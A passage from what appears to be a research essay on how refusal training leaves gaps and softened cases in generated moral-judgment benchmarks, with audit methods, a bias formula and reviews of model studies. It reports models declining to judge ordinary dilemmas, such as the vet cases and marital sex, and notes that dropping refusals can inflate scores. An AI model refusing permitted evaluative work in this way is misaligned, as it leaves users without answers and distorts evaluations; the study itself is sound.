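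The same applies to Sauter and Schirmer's variations on MoralChoice. Variations are good for studying how context changes a judgment because the researcher can change one detail and keep the rest, but this also means they don't add content that the original lacks. For example, ten variations on the surgeon's mistake would be ten more scenarios filed under "do not kill" in which nobody decides to kill.

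## How to measure the gap and its effect on a score

A benchmark with ten scenarios about careless surgeons has a gap only if its builder meant to test judgments about deliberate killing. To measure a gap, an auditor therefore needs to know which cases the builder wanted, what the generator returned for each, and how grave the finished scenarios are. None of the dataset builders discussed so far reports a complete audit, although most of the steps have a precedent in their work or in moral psychology.

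### State the target set

Whether a set of scenarios has a gap depends on what it is meant to measure. A dataset with no torture scenarios may be complete for studying how a model judges the quarrels that users bring to a chatbot, but it has a large gap for testing whether the model's judgments hold up across everything the criminal law covers.

The proportions matter as much as the range. Murder is rare among the moral problems most people face, so a target set based on frequency might contain no murders in 1,000 cases. A builder who worries about a model's worst possible mistakes would include many more. Either choice can be reasonable, but every later number depends on it. A builder who chooses after seeing the dataset can pick a target that makes almost any gap disappear, so the builder should write the statement before making the first request. It can be as short as this: "1,000 situations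 in which an adult has to act or has acted, 70% of them ordinary conflicts at home or work, and 30% of them cases of serious violence, sexual wrongdoing, taboo, crime or political repression."

### Divide it by subject and severity

The next step is to split the target set into cells, each with a subject, a level of severity and a number of cases. Six subjects (the five that models tend to avoid, plus everyday conflicts) at four levels of severity make 24 cells, each with about 42 of the 1,000 cases if the cases are divided equally. A much finer grid would leave cells with five or ten cases, too few for a useful survival rate.

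Measuring the gap requires classifying scenarios by both subject and severity, because a full quota of crime scenarios may contain only petty thefts, and a generator might write freely about murder but avoid equally grave sexual crimes.

Severity here means how grave the wrong is, regardless of how vividly it is described. "The officer broke three of the prisoner's fingers" describes a grave act plainly, while a page of lurid prose can describe a slap. An auditor who confuses severity with vividness will think a generator that writes soberly has softened everything.

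### Log every request and outcome

For each target case, the log should contain the exact prompt and seed examples, the model's version, any system prompt, the date, the provider's status code and the raw output. It should also record what happened to the scenario afterward, including which script or reviewer removed it and why. Without that history, an auditor may blame the generator for cases that a duplicate filter deleted.

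The gap should be measured by counting target cases rather than attempts. Suppose a generator refuses 60% of requests for scenarios about sexual violence, and the builder tries each case up to three times. If the attempts are independent, only 0.6³, or about 22%, of the cases end without a scenario, so the survival rate is about 78% despite the 60% refusal rate. In practice attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a generator that refuses a prompt once will often refuse it again. Builders then reword the prompt until it works, and the wording that works may ask for something milder. The log should keep the original request next to the reworded one, or the softening will look like the builder's own choice.

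The auditor also needs a rule for classifying the outcomes. In the invented example from the first section, 100 requests about sexual violence yielded 15 scenarios as requested and 25 stories about an unwelcome compliment at work. If the auditor counts the compliment stories as softened versions, 40% of the cases survived, but if she counts them as substitutes, only 15% did. A workable rule is to ask whether the act in the story still belongs under the requested heading. An unwelcome compliment isn't sexual violence, so these 25 stories are substitutes and should be removed from that cell of the grid, even if they are well written.

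### Have people rate severity twice

The survival rate doesn't measure softening, because softened scenarios count as survivors. Detecting it requires people to rate the severity the builder requested and the severity the generator delivered on the same scale. One group can rate one-sentence summaries of the requests and another can rate the finished scenarios, both in random order and without knowing who or what wrote them.

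The scale should probably have several parts. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* offers a model. It had 25 adults from the staff of two Tehran hospitals rate 150 short real-life scenarios on 13 seven-point scales, including harm, illegality, violation of social norms and emotional aversion. Separate ratings matter most for harmless taboos. The story of the adult siblings scores low on harm however a generator writes it. Turning the sex into a kiss would lower the ratings for aversion and norm violation but not the rating for harm.

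Subtracting delivered severity from requested severity can overstate the softening, because a bare summary such as "a guard beats a prisoner to death" may seem worse than any full scenario that explains the guard's situation. To correct for this, the auditor can have people write scenarios for a sample of the requests. Suppose the requests average 6.0 on the seven-point scale, the generator's scenarios 3.5 and the human-written ones 5.2. The generator's shortfall is then 1.7 points rather than 2.5, because the human-written scenarios also fell 0.8 points below the requests.

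Using a language model as the rater would be cheaper than using people, but it could share the generator's weaknesses and might refuse to rate the gravest items. People may also decline, and they should be free to. The auditor has to record which items they skip, because an average over only the items everyone was willing to read would leave out the grave cases the audit is meant to measure.

### Compare the dataset with a reference set

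A log covers only what the builder requested. If the list of topics has no heading for purity, as in MoralChoice, the log will contain no requests about purity and therefore no refusals. An auditor can find such an omission by using a reference set, a collection of cases from another source. The auditor sorts the reference set and the generated dataset into the same grid, mixes their cases for the severity raters, and looks for cells that are well filled in the reference set but empty, sparse or milder in the generated dataset.

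This comparison works only for subjects that the reference set contains. If neither collection has political cases, the comparison will show no difference, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that nothing is missing.

#### The Moral Foundations Vignettes

The Moral Foundations Vignettes are an obvious candidate because psychologists wrote them to cover the five foundations of Moral Foundations Theory plus liberty. The full set has 132 one-sentence scenarios, each beginning with "You see" and describing somebody violating one foundation. In a typical loyalty vignette, a man secretly votes against his wife in a local beauty pageant. People rated how wrong each act was, and an auditor can use those ratings to anchor a severity scale.

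The vignettes' gaps are deliberate. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the vignettes to test language models in *MoralBench*, and note that the set excludes obviously political content and references to specific social groups. The exclusion makes sense for the original purpose because psychologists use the vignettes to compare the morality of liberals and conservatives. If a vignette mentioned abortion or a political party, the answers would partly measure politics. But an auditor who used only the vignettes would never find a shortage of political cases in a model's scenarios. The auditor would also miss a shortage of desecrated flags and crosses, which the psychologists left out of the purity vignettes because people may object to them for reasons of loyalty or authority. The purity vignettes do include incest and eating a dead pet dog.

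The psychologists' selection criteria probably also made grave cases less likely to be included. They wanted events that could plausibly occur in everyday life, and they kept a vignette only if at least 60% of raters agreed on which foundation it violated. Many of the worst acts violate several foundations at once. Rape, for example, is cruel and coercive, and many people would also call it degrading, so raters might well split their votes and leave the vignette below the 60% threshold.

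The recommended subset of 90 vignettes has 27 for care and 10 for purity. Those numbers reflect which vignettes passed the statistical tests, not how often each concern arises in real life. They are therefore not a guide to what a generated dataset should contain, and a dataset with 11% purity is no more realistic for matching them.

#### r/AmItheAsshole

Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole has far more cases, written by people about their own lives. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) analyzed 369,161 of its posts in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* and found that the most common dilemmas were about relational obligations, meaning what people owe to family, friends and others close to them.

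The forum has many posts, but its rules exclude some subjects. The Prindle Institute (2020) described it as open to any conflict that doesn't involve physical violence. The list of banned subjects has apparently grown since then. Reagle's *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, which draws on interviews with moderators and on the forum's rules as of 2024, reports that the forum bans stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence. These bans cover two of the five subjects that models tend to avoid, and parts of others. A generated dataset with no scenarios about rape or assault could therefore look complete when compared with hundreds of thousands of real posts.

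The forum also required a conflict between people in which the poster might be at fault, a central rule among the 14 it had in 2020 (The Ringer, 2020). One moderator gave the example of users who ask whether they were wrong to quit a job, which she considered a conflict with capitalism rather than with a person. By that standard, the case of the woman who cleans her bathroom with an old flag would qualify only if somebody objected, and the same would be true of tax evasion and other wrongs without an identifiable victim.

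Bans don't keep out every prohibited post, and they change over time. One post that circulated in 2020 described a man who put his penis into his own labeled jar of peanut butter, which a roommate later ate from. Few purity vignettes are as disgusting, but the post may predate the ban on sexual stories. Early in the pandemic, the moderators banned posts about COVID-19, then relaxed the ban in late April. An auditor should look up the rules in force when users wrote the posts, not only the current ones.

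Drawing on several forums helps somewhat. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken? (2025)* combines r/AmItheAsshole with four others, including r/AITAH, which split off from it and has its own moderation. The researchers then dropped posts that were under 50 words, contained links, or had been edited by their author. None of these filters targets a particular subject, but an auditor would want to check whether people edit painful stories more often than trivial ones.

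#### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Each of the 1,618 cases in the Moral Dilemma Dataset has a distribution of human verdicts, but the dataset may not be suitable as a reference set because its cases are retold Reddit posts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* filtered out the retold posts that GPT-4o-mini still recognized, leaving these 1,618. The originals were among the 22,451 dilemmas posted on r/AmItheAsshole between July and December 2024.

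The forum's bans therefore also limit what the dataset contains. The paper's limitations section covers the forum's language, culture and type of user, but not its rules on sex and violence. The five dilemmas it prints are all everyday conflicts, such as a supervisor who writes up her younger sister for breaking a restaurant rule. The most serious involves an injured woman whose husband, a doctor, withholds money and verbally abuses her.

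Each dilemma has a topic label, but the paper doesn't list the topics or their counts, so readers can't tell how the filter changed the mixture. The change could be large. Weddings are a common topic on the forum, and if GPT-4o-mini associates wedding quarrels with the forum, the filter will have removed most of them. The remaining dilemmas would then not be typical of the forum or of life in general.

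The retelling is also a problem, because a reference set should not have passed through a refusal-trained generator. The researchers checked whether the retellings were faithful by showing 100 people either original posts or retellings and asking who the narrator was, what kind of issue was at stake, how many people were involved and which action was in dispute. The two groups' answers agreed 86% to 92% of the time. This is decent evidence that the retellings keep the plot, but the check would not have caught softening. If GPT-4o-mini had turned a shove into a shouting match, the post would still be about a relationship conflict between two people. The public dataset contains only the retellings, to protect privacy, so only the researchers can compare severity before and after.

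The verdicts also need care because the preprint reports that 63% of comments side with the poster and 27% side against, while the published version reverses these figures. Each of the five levels of agreement among commenters contains 323 or 324 dilemmas, although the researchers describe the levels as equal in width and don't mention balancing their sizes. An auditor shouldn't use these counts to infer how often people on the forum disagree.

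Every collection has gaps, so it helps to use several whose gaps differ. The vignettes include incest but no politics, and Reddit has real quarrels but bans violence. The two together would still miss a political killing, so the auditor would need court cases, histories or another source for that cell.

### Separate refusal training from other causes

An audit may show that a dataset lost half of its torture cases but not why. To separate the effect of refusal training from other possible causes, such as mild seed examples or the wording of the prompt, a researcher can give the same prompts and seed examples to two matched models, one with refusal training and one without.

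The two models should start from the same base model and go through the same later training, except that in one run the researcher replaces every refusal and every safety-related preference pair with ordinary examples. Removing refusals only from the demonstrations isn't enough, because preference training can also teach a model to avoid a subject. Zahraei and colleagues came close to this design when they compared small Tulu models on summaries, with and without safety data in the demonstration stage. None of the moral datasets discussed so far has been tested this way.

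Comparisons that take less work measure different things. A base model follows instructions poorly, so it may fail to write a requested torture scene for reasons unrelated to refusal. Some people release versions of finished models that they have altered to refuse less. Comparing one of these with the original can show how many scenarios are lost to outright refusals. But the altered model may still soften the scenarios it writes, because the alteration doesn't necessarily undo everything the model learned from refusal training. The alteration may also make the writing worse.

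Both models should receive mild and grave requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refusal-trained model falls short of the requested severity by 2.0 points on grave requests and 0.3 on mild ones, and that its partner falls short by 1.2 and 0.2. Refusal training then seems to add 0.8 points to the shortfall on grave requests and 0.1 on mild ones, so about 0.7 points are specific to grave material. The 1.2 points that both models lose on grave requests must come from something they share, such as the prompt or the seeds. The researcher can test whether the seeds contribute by repeating the experiment with graver ones. If the shortfall drops equally in both models, the seeds caused that part of it.

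The severity ratings cover only the scenarios the models wrote, so refusals need to be counted separately. At conventional levels of significance and power, it takes about 200 independent requests per model for each subject to distinguish a survival rate of 90% from one of 80%. The requests should describe 200 different cases, because 200 samples from one prompt mainly show how the models respond to that prompt.

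The result applies to the pair of models in the experiment. A commercial generator may have had very different training, which its developer keeps secret. The researcher can send it the same requests and see whether it leaves out the same subjects as the refusal-trained model. A close match would make refusal training a more plausible explanation for the commercial model's omissions but wouldn't prove it.

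### How missing cases change a score

A dataset's missing cases make its scores wrong only if models do better or worse on those cases than on the rest.

Let *a* be the survival rate of a target case and *m* the evaluated model's score on it, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Write E for an average over the whole target set. The score that the builder wants is the target mean, E[m]. But in the finished dataset each case counts only as often as it survives, so in a large dataset the benchmark mean is

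E[a × m] / E[a]

Subtracting the target mean gives

E[a × m] / E[a] − E[m] = (E[a × m] − E[a] × E[m]) / E[a]

The expression in parentheses on the right is the definition of the covariance of *a* and *m*, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. So

**benchmark mean − target mean = Cov(a, m) / E[a]**

Survey statisticians use the same formula for the bias caused by people who don't answer a questionnaire. If a model does better on the cases that survive more often, the covariance is positive and the benchmark overstates the model's performance. Because E[a] is in the denominator, the same covariance biases the score more when fewer cases survive. The formula also works when cases have no correct answer, since *m* can be how often a model chooses a certain option or how far its verdicts are from people's.

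### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A target set has 1,000 cases, of which 700 are everyday conflicts and 300 are hard cases, meaning they are hard to get from the generator.

| | Everyday | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the target set | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Survival rate | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.725 |
| Cases in the finished dataset | 665 | 60 | 725 |

Hard cases make up 30% of the target set but only 8.3% (60 of 725) of the finished dataset. Suppose two models take the test.

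| | Score on everyday cases | Score on hard cases | Benchmark mean | Target mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| Model B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 85.5% | 84.2% |

Model A scores 2.0 points higher than the other model on the benchmark but would score 3.2 points lower on the target set. Anyone who chose by benchmark score would pick Model A, which makes twice as many mistakes on hard cases.

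The formula gives the same result. With two groups, the covariance is the product of their shares, the difference in their survival rates and the difference in the model's scores. For A this is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.04725, and dividing by 0.725 gives a bias of 0.065, or 6.5 points. For B, whose two scores differ by 0.06, the bias is 1.3 points. The ranking reverses because the two biases differ by 5.2 points, which is more than B's real lead. An equal bias would have inflated both scores without changing the ranking.

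An auditor who knows the survival rates can calculate the largest possible bias before testing any model. With these rates, a model that got all the everyday cases right and all the hard cases wrong would score 91.7% instead of 70%, so omission can't inflate a score by more than about 22 points.

### When the bias is zero or negative

The bias is zero whenever the covariance is zero, which happens if every kind of case survives equally often or if the model scores equally well on every kind. With more than two kinds of cases, biases can also cancel. For example, a generator might drop sexual cases that a model judges badly and political cases that it judges well. If the two effects cancel, that model's overall score will be correct, but the scores of other models might not be.

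The bias can also be negative, because many grave acts are easy to judge. A model that gives uncertain answers about a broken promise may easily classify a murder for money as wrong. If the generator refuses to write the murder scenario, the benchmark score will understate the model's ability. The earlier example assumes that models do worse on the missing cases, and the next section considers whether real models do.

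### What reweighting can repair

If some hard cases survive, the builder can weight each finished case by 1/*a*, which is about 1.05 for an everyday case and 5 for a hard one. The 60 hard cases then count as the original 300, and the expected scores return to 81.0% for A and 84.2% for B.

This repair works only if the surviving cases are typical of the missing ones, and they may well be the mildest. If A scores 0.75 on the 60 surviving cases but would score 0.60 on all 300, its reweighted score is 85.5%, which is still 4.5 points too high. Splitting the hard cases by severity before weighting reduces this error, as long as every level has surviving cases.

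Reweighting also can't restore the lost precision. The standard error (the typical error due to chance) of A's score on 60 hard cases is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60), or about 6 points. With all 300, it would be under 3. The overall reweighted scores each have a standard error of about 2 points, which is large next to B's real lead of 3.2. If the two models' errors are independent, A would come out ahead about one time in eight. Both models answer the same questions, so comparing them item by item may reduce this risk.

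Softening is a different problem because the hard cases are present but milder. Suppose the 60 surviving hard cases are all so mild that A scores 0.90 on them, the same as on everyday cases. A's benchmark mean is then 90%, and reweighting doesn't change it because both groups have the same score. The target mean remains 81%.

To see why, let *m′* be the model's score on the version that the generator delivered. The full error is then

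Cov(a, m) / E[a] + E[a × (m′ − m)] / E[a]

The first term is the omission bias described earlier, which is 6.5 points for A. The second is the effect of softening, which is 2.5 points. Reweighting removes the first term but makes the softened cases count five times as much, which raises the second term from 2.5 to 9 points. The total stays at 9 points, but a builder who reweights without severity ratings could easily believe the score is now right.

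### When no hard case survives

If no hard cases survive, or the survivors are all so soft that the auditor has to discard them, there is nothing to reweight. The benchmark then consists of 665 everyday cases, and Model A scores 90%. Its everyday score contributes 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 to the target mean. The hard cases contribute between zero, if A gets them all wrong, and 0.30, if it gets them all right, so A's true mean is between 63% and 93%.

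The range for B is 60.2% to 90.2%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the benchmark doesn't show which model is better on the target set, even though A leads by four points on the benchmark itself. Having 66,500 everyday cases instead of 665 wouldn't narrow either range, because the width equals the missing share of the target set, which is 30 points here.

The auditor can narrow the range by assuming that A does no better on hard cases than on everyday ones, which makes its mean at most 90%. But that assumption could be false for the murder committed for money. A few real cases are more useful. If the builder obtained 30 typical hard cases from another source and A got 60% of them right, a conventional 95% confidence interval for its target mean would be about 11 percentage points wide instead of 30.

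## How models behave on the cases usually left out

Whether missing cases distort a score depends on how models judge them. The direct test would be to have people write out in full the scenarios that a generator refused or softened, then compare a model's judgments on them with its judgments on the rest of the dataset. The studies in this section instead tested models on grave, taboo or contested cases from other sources. Their results suggest that models have more trouble when competing values are evenly balanced, and perhaps when purity is at stake, than when the harm is severe.

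### High-stakes dilemmas

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collects 345 dilemmas in which a decision could lead to deaths or large financial losses. People wrote the dilemmas, which come from websites on medicine, business, journalism and government. In one kind of case, a doctor has to decide which patient gets a kidney when one of them is a close friend.

In this test, the model predicts whether a character would find a given action acceptable, rather than giving its own opinion. It can answer yes, no or ambiguous. Each dilemma comes with 11 descriptions of a "Character A" who holds certain values, for 3,795 descriptions in all. Some characters care about only one side of the conflict, and some care about both but put one first. Others change their minds, or are given a reason to and don't. In each dilemma, one character endorses both sides equally from the start, and the right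 answer for that character is "ambiguous".

| Model | Accuracy overall | Character puts one value first | Character is evenly torn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.89% | 95.22% | 51.01% |
| GPT-5 | 86.14% | 95.36% | 24.06% |
| Mistral 123B | 85.09% | 85.22% | 62.90% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 84.54% | 96.96% | 12.46% |

When a character was evenly torn, GPT-5 and DeepSeek 3.1 usually picked a side, so they scored below the 33% that random guessing would give. Mistral 123B did best of the 14 models but still missed more than a third. Two people who knew nothing about the research answered questions on 50 of the dilemmas and got 92.8% right overall.

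GPT-5 drops from 95% to 24% between the two right-hand columns. Both columns use the same 345 dilemmas and differ in the character, so the drop doesn't show that models fail when the stakes are high. Lee and colleagues had no matched set of everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 might do just as badly on quarrels about borrowed cars or wedding invitations if the characters were evenly torn. GPT-4o drafted the characters and people then revised them, so the ambivalence is partly a model's idea of how a torn person sounds.

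The overall scores show how little a small group of hard cases can affect an average. Only one description in 11 is of an evenly torn character, so GPT-5 can miss three quarters of these and still score 86% overall.

Models that reason at length before answering did better overall than their predecessors but usually did worse on characters who are torn over what to do. In one example, the character must either debit a customer's account without consent or see a colleague lose her job. Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the possibility that the character might see the debit as a necessary evil, but its final answer was an unqualified no.

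CLASH also covers few of the subjects that generators tend to avoid. A third of its dilemmas are about journalism, 32% about business, 23% about medicine and 11% about government. These are questions of professional ethics, so CLASH includes almost nothing about sexual wrongdoing or taboo outside the workplace.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* supports the idea that a case's difficulty for models depends more on how much people disagree about it than on how serious it is. The study uses everyday disputes from a Reddit forum and finds that models' judgments align closely with people's when most people agree. A dispute about an inheritance could therefore be harder for a model to judge than a murder. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity.

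To isolate the effect of severity, a researcher has to vary it and keep everything else the same. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) did this with dilemmas about whether to report somebody for wrongdoing. Models chose to report more often when the offense was more severe and less often when the offender was close to them, broadly as earlier research found in people. The study collected no human answers to its own scenarios, so it can't show whether models judge the severe versions less accurately. If a generator softens an embezzlement into a padded expense claim, the evaluated model will probably recommend reporting less often, and a reader could mistake this for leniency toward embezzlers.

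### Purity compared with care and fairness

Researchers can use the Moral Foundations Vignettes to compare purity with other moral concerns. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 of the vignettes to 21 models from six companies. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and he compared their average ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans.

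The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. Within most companies' model families, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. If a benchmark measures agreement with people, a shortage of sanctity scenarios would therefore make most models look closer to people than they are, and would overstate the agreement most for the most capable models.

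A shortage of purity content accounts for only part of the problem, because the widest gap was on loyalty, which models have no evident reason to avoid writing about. A model whose ratings differ from people's also isn't necessarily wrong. One of the sanctity vignettes describes a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. Somebody who believes that harmless acts can't be wrong would say that a model that gives this a low wrongness rating is right and the public is mistaken. Kirgis's main results average the ratings within each foundation, so they don't show whether models rate the harmless taboo violations in particular as less wrong than people do.

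*MM-MoralBench* (2024), which tests models on pictures combined with text, found a sharper contrast. People rated sanctity violations as the most wrong, while most models did worst on them. The models often classed moral violations as acceptable, as outside morality, or as violations of care or fairness. Pictures can add their own difficulty, because a model that misreads an image of a desecrated altar may answer wrongly for that reason alone.

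Later work raises doubts about whether models have a settled view of purity. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of vignettes and asked them to choose the worse violation. The vignettes covered seven moral principles, with physical and emotional harm counted separately. The researchers divided the vignettes into six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, so each model faced 12 sets of choices.

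If a model weighs principles against one another, its choices should fit a ranking. If it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. By the most lenient of the three tests, choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of these rankings. Sanctity's position varied the most, from the top of some rankings to the bottom of others. No principle rose or fell steadily as the vignettes became more severe, so severity didn't explain the variation.

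Reversing the order of the two vignettes changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm first in the original order and second to last in the reversed one. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible hierarchy, with sanctity always second or third. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

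The averaged hierarchy also puts sanctity above fairness, which fits poorly with Kirgis's results. Wasson and colleagues tested newer models and asked them to choose the worse of two acts rather than rate one, which may explain the difference. They also read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word, with reasoning switched off, and reasoning might have made the answers more consistent. Still, anyone who publishes a single purity score for a model should report how much it varies with the order and choice of items, which requires more than a handful of purity scenarios.

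A model's ratings also poorly predict the advice it would give. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, the models' purity scores on the questionnaire barely agreed with their advice on the purity dilemmas, so a model that endorses chastity on a questionnaire may not recommend it to a user.

### Violence

Myers and Gao (2025) found the models almost uniformly peaceful in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, the only study here devoted to violence. They used ten vignettes about everyday conflicts, which psychologists had developed from interviews with offenders and other people in Canada. When the models had to choose among ten responses, from ignoring the provocation to hitting or kicking the other person, they picked the most passive options for every vignette.

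Myers and Gao then calculated the probability that five open models assigned to prewritten passive, nonviolent and violent replies. The violent reply was the most probable 77% of the time for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from DeepSeek, 51% for Mistral 7B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Their conclusion that models camouflage violent tendencies seems too strong. The probability of a sentence depends on its length and wording, and a model may have learned that a provoked man is likely to throw a punch without being inclined to recommend it.

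The passive choices are more informative, but they leave open the important question of whether the models would recognize justified force, because the vignettes measure reactions to provocation. Always choosing the mildest response is a good policy when a man insults you in a bar, but not when he is strangling somebody. Most of the models are also small or old by current standards.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 established dilemmas, several of them about killing. In each, one option harms somebody or breaks a moral rule for the greater good. The models rated both options many times in answer to differently worded questions, and Huang combined the ratings into a score from −1 (fully for keeping the rule) to 1 (fully for breaking it).

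In the main comparison of 18 dilemmas, the models' second-strongest lean toward breaking the rule was on killing a tyrant. In the Oversight Board's test, however, models refused over 90% of requests to justify or celebrate violence against political leaders. The models and tasks differ, but it would be rash to infer how a model judges political killing from its refusal to write in favor of it.

Grave cases can also reveal large differences between models. On a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.99, while the other models averaged about −0.67. Huang read some of its answers and found consistent arguments for the greater good in them, so the score did not come from misreading the scale. A benchmark without such a case would miss this difference, which is one of the most important things a user could learn about the model.

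### Sex, abortion and assisted dying

High overall agreement with people could hide failures on these subjects. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 Americans rate 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The correlation between the models' ratings and the average human ratings ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. These correlations pool all the scenarios and mostly reflect that models, like people, rate cruelty low and kindness high, so ten badly judged scenarios about sex would hardly lower them. Despite its correlation of 0.97, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 1.00, which means its ratings typically missed by about a point on the nine-point scale.

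Agreement was weaker on a survey about family life and gender roles in 32 countries. GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with the countries' average answers at 0.60, and Llama 3.3 70B's at 0.50. Too much else changed in this comparison to establish whether models understand family morality less well than other subjects. The models were different, the questions asked for opinions rather than verdicts on a scenario, and the task included predicting differences between people in different countries, such as Danes and Filipinos.

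*EvalMORAAL* (2025) and *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compare models with the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys, which include abortion, homosexuality, casual sex, suicide and euthanasia. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) put 19 World Values Survey items, including euthanasia and divorce, to Chinese models and concluded that American values persist in them. These surveys cover subjects that generated datasets lack, but only as general categories. A model can match the public's average view of abortion and still misjudge the case of a 15-year-old whose parents are forcing her to have one.

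Assisted dying is the exception, because Huang's dilemmas include an actual case in two versions, one about acting and one about failing to act. These ranked fourth and fifth of the 18 dilemmas in how far the models leaned toward breaking the rule. The ranking covers only one set of familiar dilemmas, which may have been in the models' training data.

Huang's main finding is that the wording of a question can change a model's answer. A model that says yes to "Do you approve?" should say no to "Do you oppose?", but many models didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, leaned strongly toward "no" on both questions. The effect was largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and nearly vanished where it had a firm view. A dataset of clear-cut everyday cases can therefore make a model look immune to wording only because it has no questions on which the model is close to undecided.

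### When a model declines to judge

Sometimes the evaluated model declines to judge a scenario, which is a separate problem from a generator declining to write one. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reports that in August 2024, Llama 3.1 405B would not agree or disagree with the statement that sexual relations between married couples are normal. The model also refused to answer about suicide, because an answer might "promote or normalize" it.

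How often this happens varies widely. The table combines figures from Huang's study, *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), and *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), which tests for demographic bias in moral judgments.

| Model | Task | Share it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes-or-no questions, with the person's identity stated openly | 99.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | The same questions, with the identity concealed in a puzzle | 1.5–3.4% |
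| Llama 3.1 8B | Choosing an action, with the identity stated openly | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Moral decisions presented as text | 0.55–1.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off or at low effort | Rating two versions of a dilemma about a vet | 98–99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a reasoning allowance of 8,000 tokens | The same ratings | 0% |

Most current models in the bias test answered nearly everything. When models do refuse, the refusals seem to depend on surface features and settings as much as on the moral question. Gemma 2 answered once the identity was harder to spot. Changing the reasoning setting alone took Claude Sonnet 4.6 from almost total refusal to none, even though it used a median of only seven reasoning tokens. Huang also saw the same model start to refuse the vet dilemmas between two rounds of data collection.

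A dilemma's subject is also a poor guide to whether a model will refuse it. Claude models that readily rated assisted suicide and tyrannicide refused the dilemmas about the vet, while the GPT models answered the vet dilemmas without exception. Predictions about which items will go unanswered may well be wrong, so the only safe way to find out is to count the refusals.

Refusal counts can include responses that aren't refusals. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that many apparent refusals on its dilemmas were formatting failures, and that small changes to the prompt had a fairly large effect on how often models responded. In Huang's study, a filter flagged 121 answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals. In 118 of them, the model had engaged with the question but objected to putting a moral judgment on a numerical scale, and 81 of these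 were about assisted suicide. That objection is a position on the case, or at least on how to discuss it, and a script that deletes flagged answers removes it from the data.

Even an outright refusal may contain a moral judgment. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined the reasons models give for refusing requests and found that most models framed their refusals mainly in ethical terms. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time, while GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of cases. The text of a refusal that gives a reason is worth keeping in a benchmark, even if nobody can score it.

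#### How dropping refusals hides behavior again

Researchers often leave unanswered items out of the score because there is no answer to mark. If the dataset is already short of hard cases, this reduces their share further. In the previous section's worked example, the 60 surviving hard cases made up 8.3% of the finished dataset. If a model declines half of them and answers everything else, hard cases make up only 4.3% of its scored answers.

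It can also reward the model for declining. Model A in that example would answer 24 of the 60 hard cases wrongly and score 87.5% on the whole benchmark. If it declined only those 24, its score would rise to 90.5% without any more right answers. A user with one of those 24 problems would get no help, and the score would not show this.

Dropping an item for one model also means that the models are tested on different items. Huang avoided this by removing the vet dilemmas from the main comparison for every model and reporting them separately. That makes the comparison fair, but two cases on which the models behaved most differently now appear only in the separate report.

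Forcing an answer is the usual alternative to leaving a case out. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* added strict instructions to its questionnaires to reduce refusals on sensitive items. This fills gaps in the data, but users don't normally give such instructions, so the model may never give the forced answer in practice. A builder can report both how often the model declines an ordinary request for a judgment on each subject and what it says when told to answer. The score should then appear with the number of answers it is based on.

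### Refusing to help and judging a case

Safety tests contain plenty of grave material, but they mostly don't measure moral judgment, so a moral benchmark still needs hard cases. If a user asks how to get a lethal drug for his dying mother, a safety test may count a refusal as the right response. But suppose a daughter asks whether her brother did wrong when he gave their mother the drug last year. The death has already happened, nobody is requesting a method, and a refusal leaves her question unanswered. A model could pass every test of the first kind without showing how it judges the brother.

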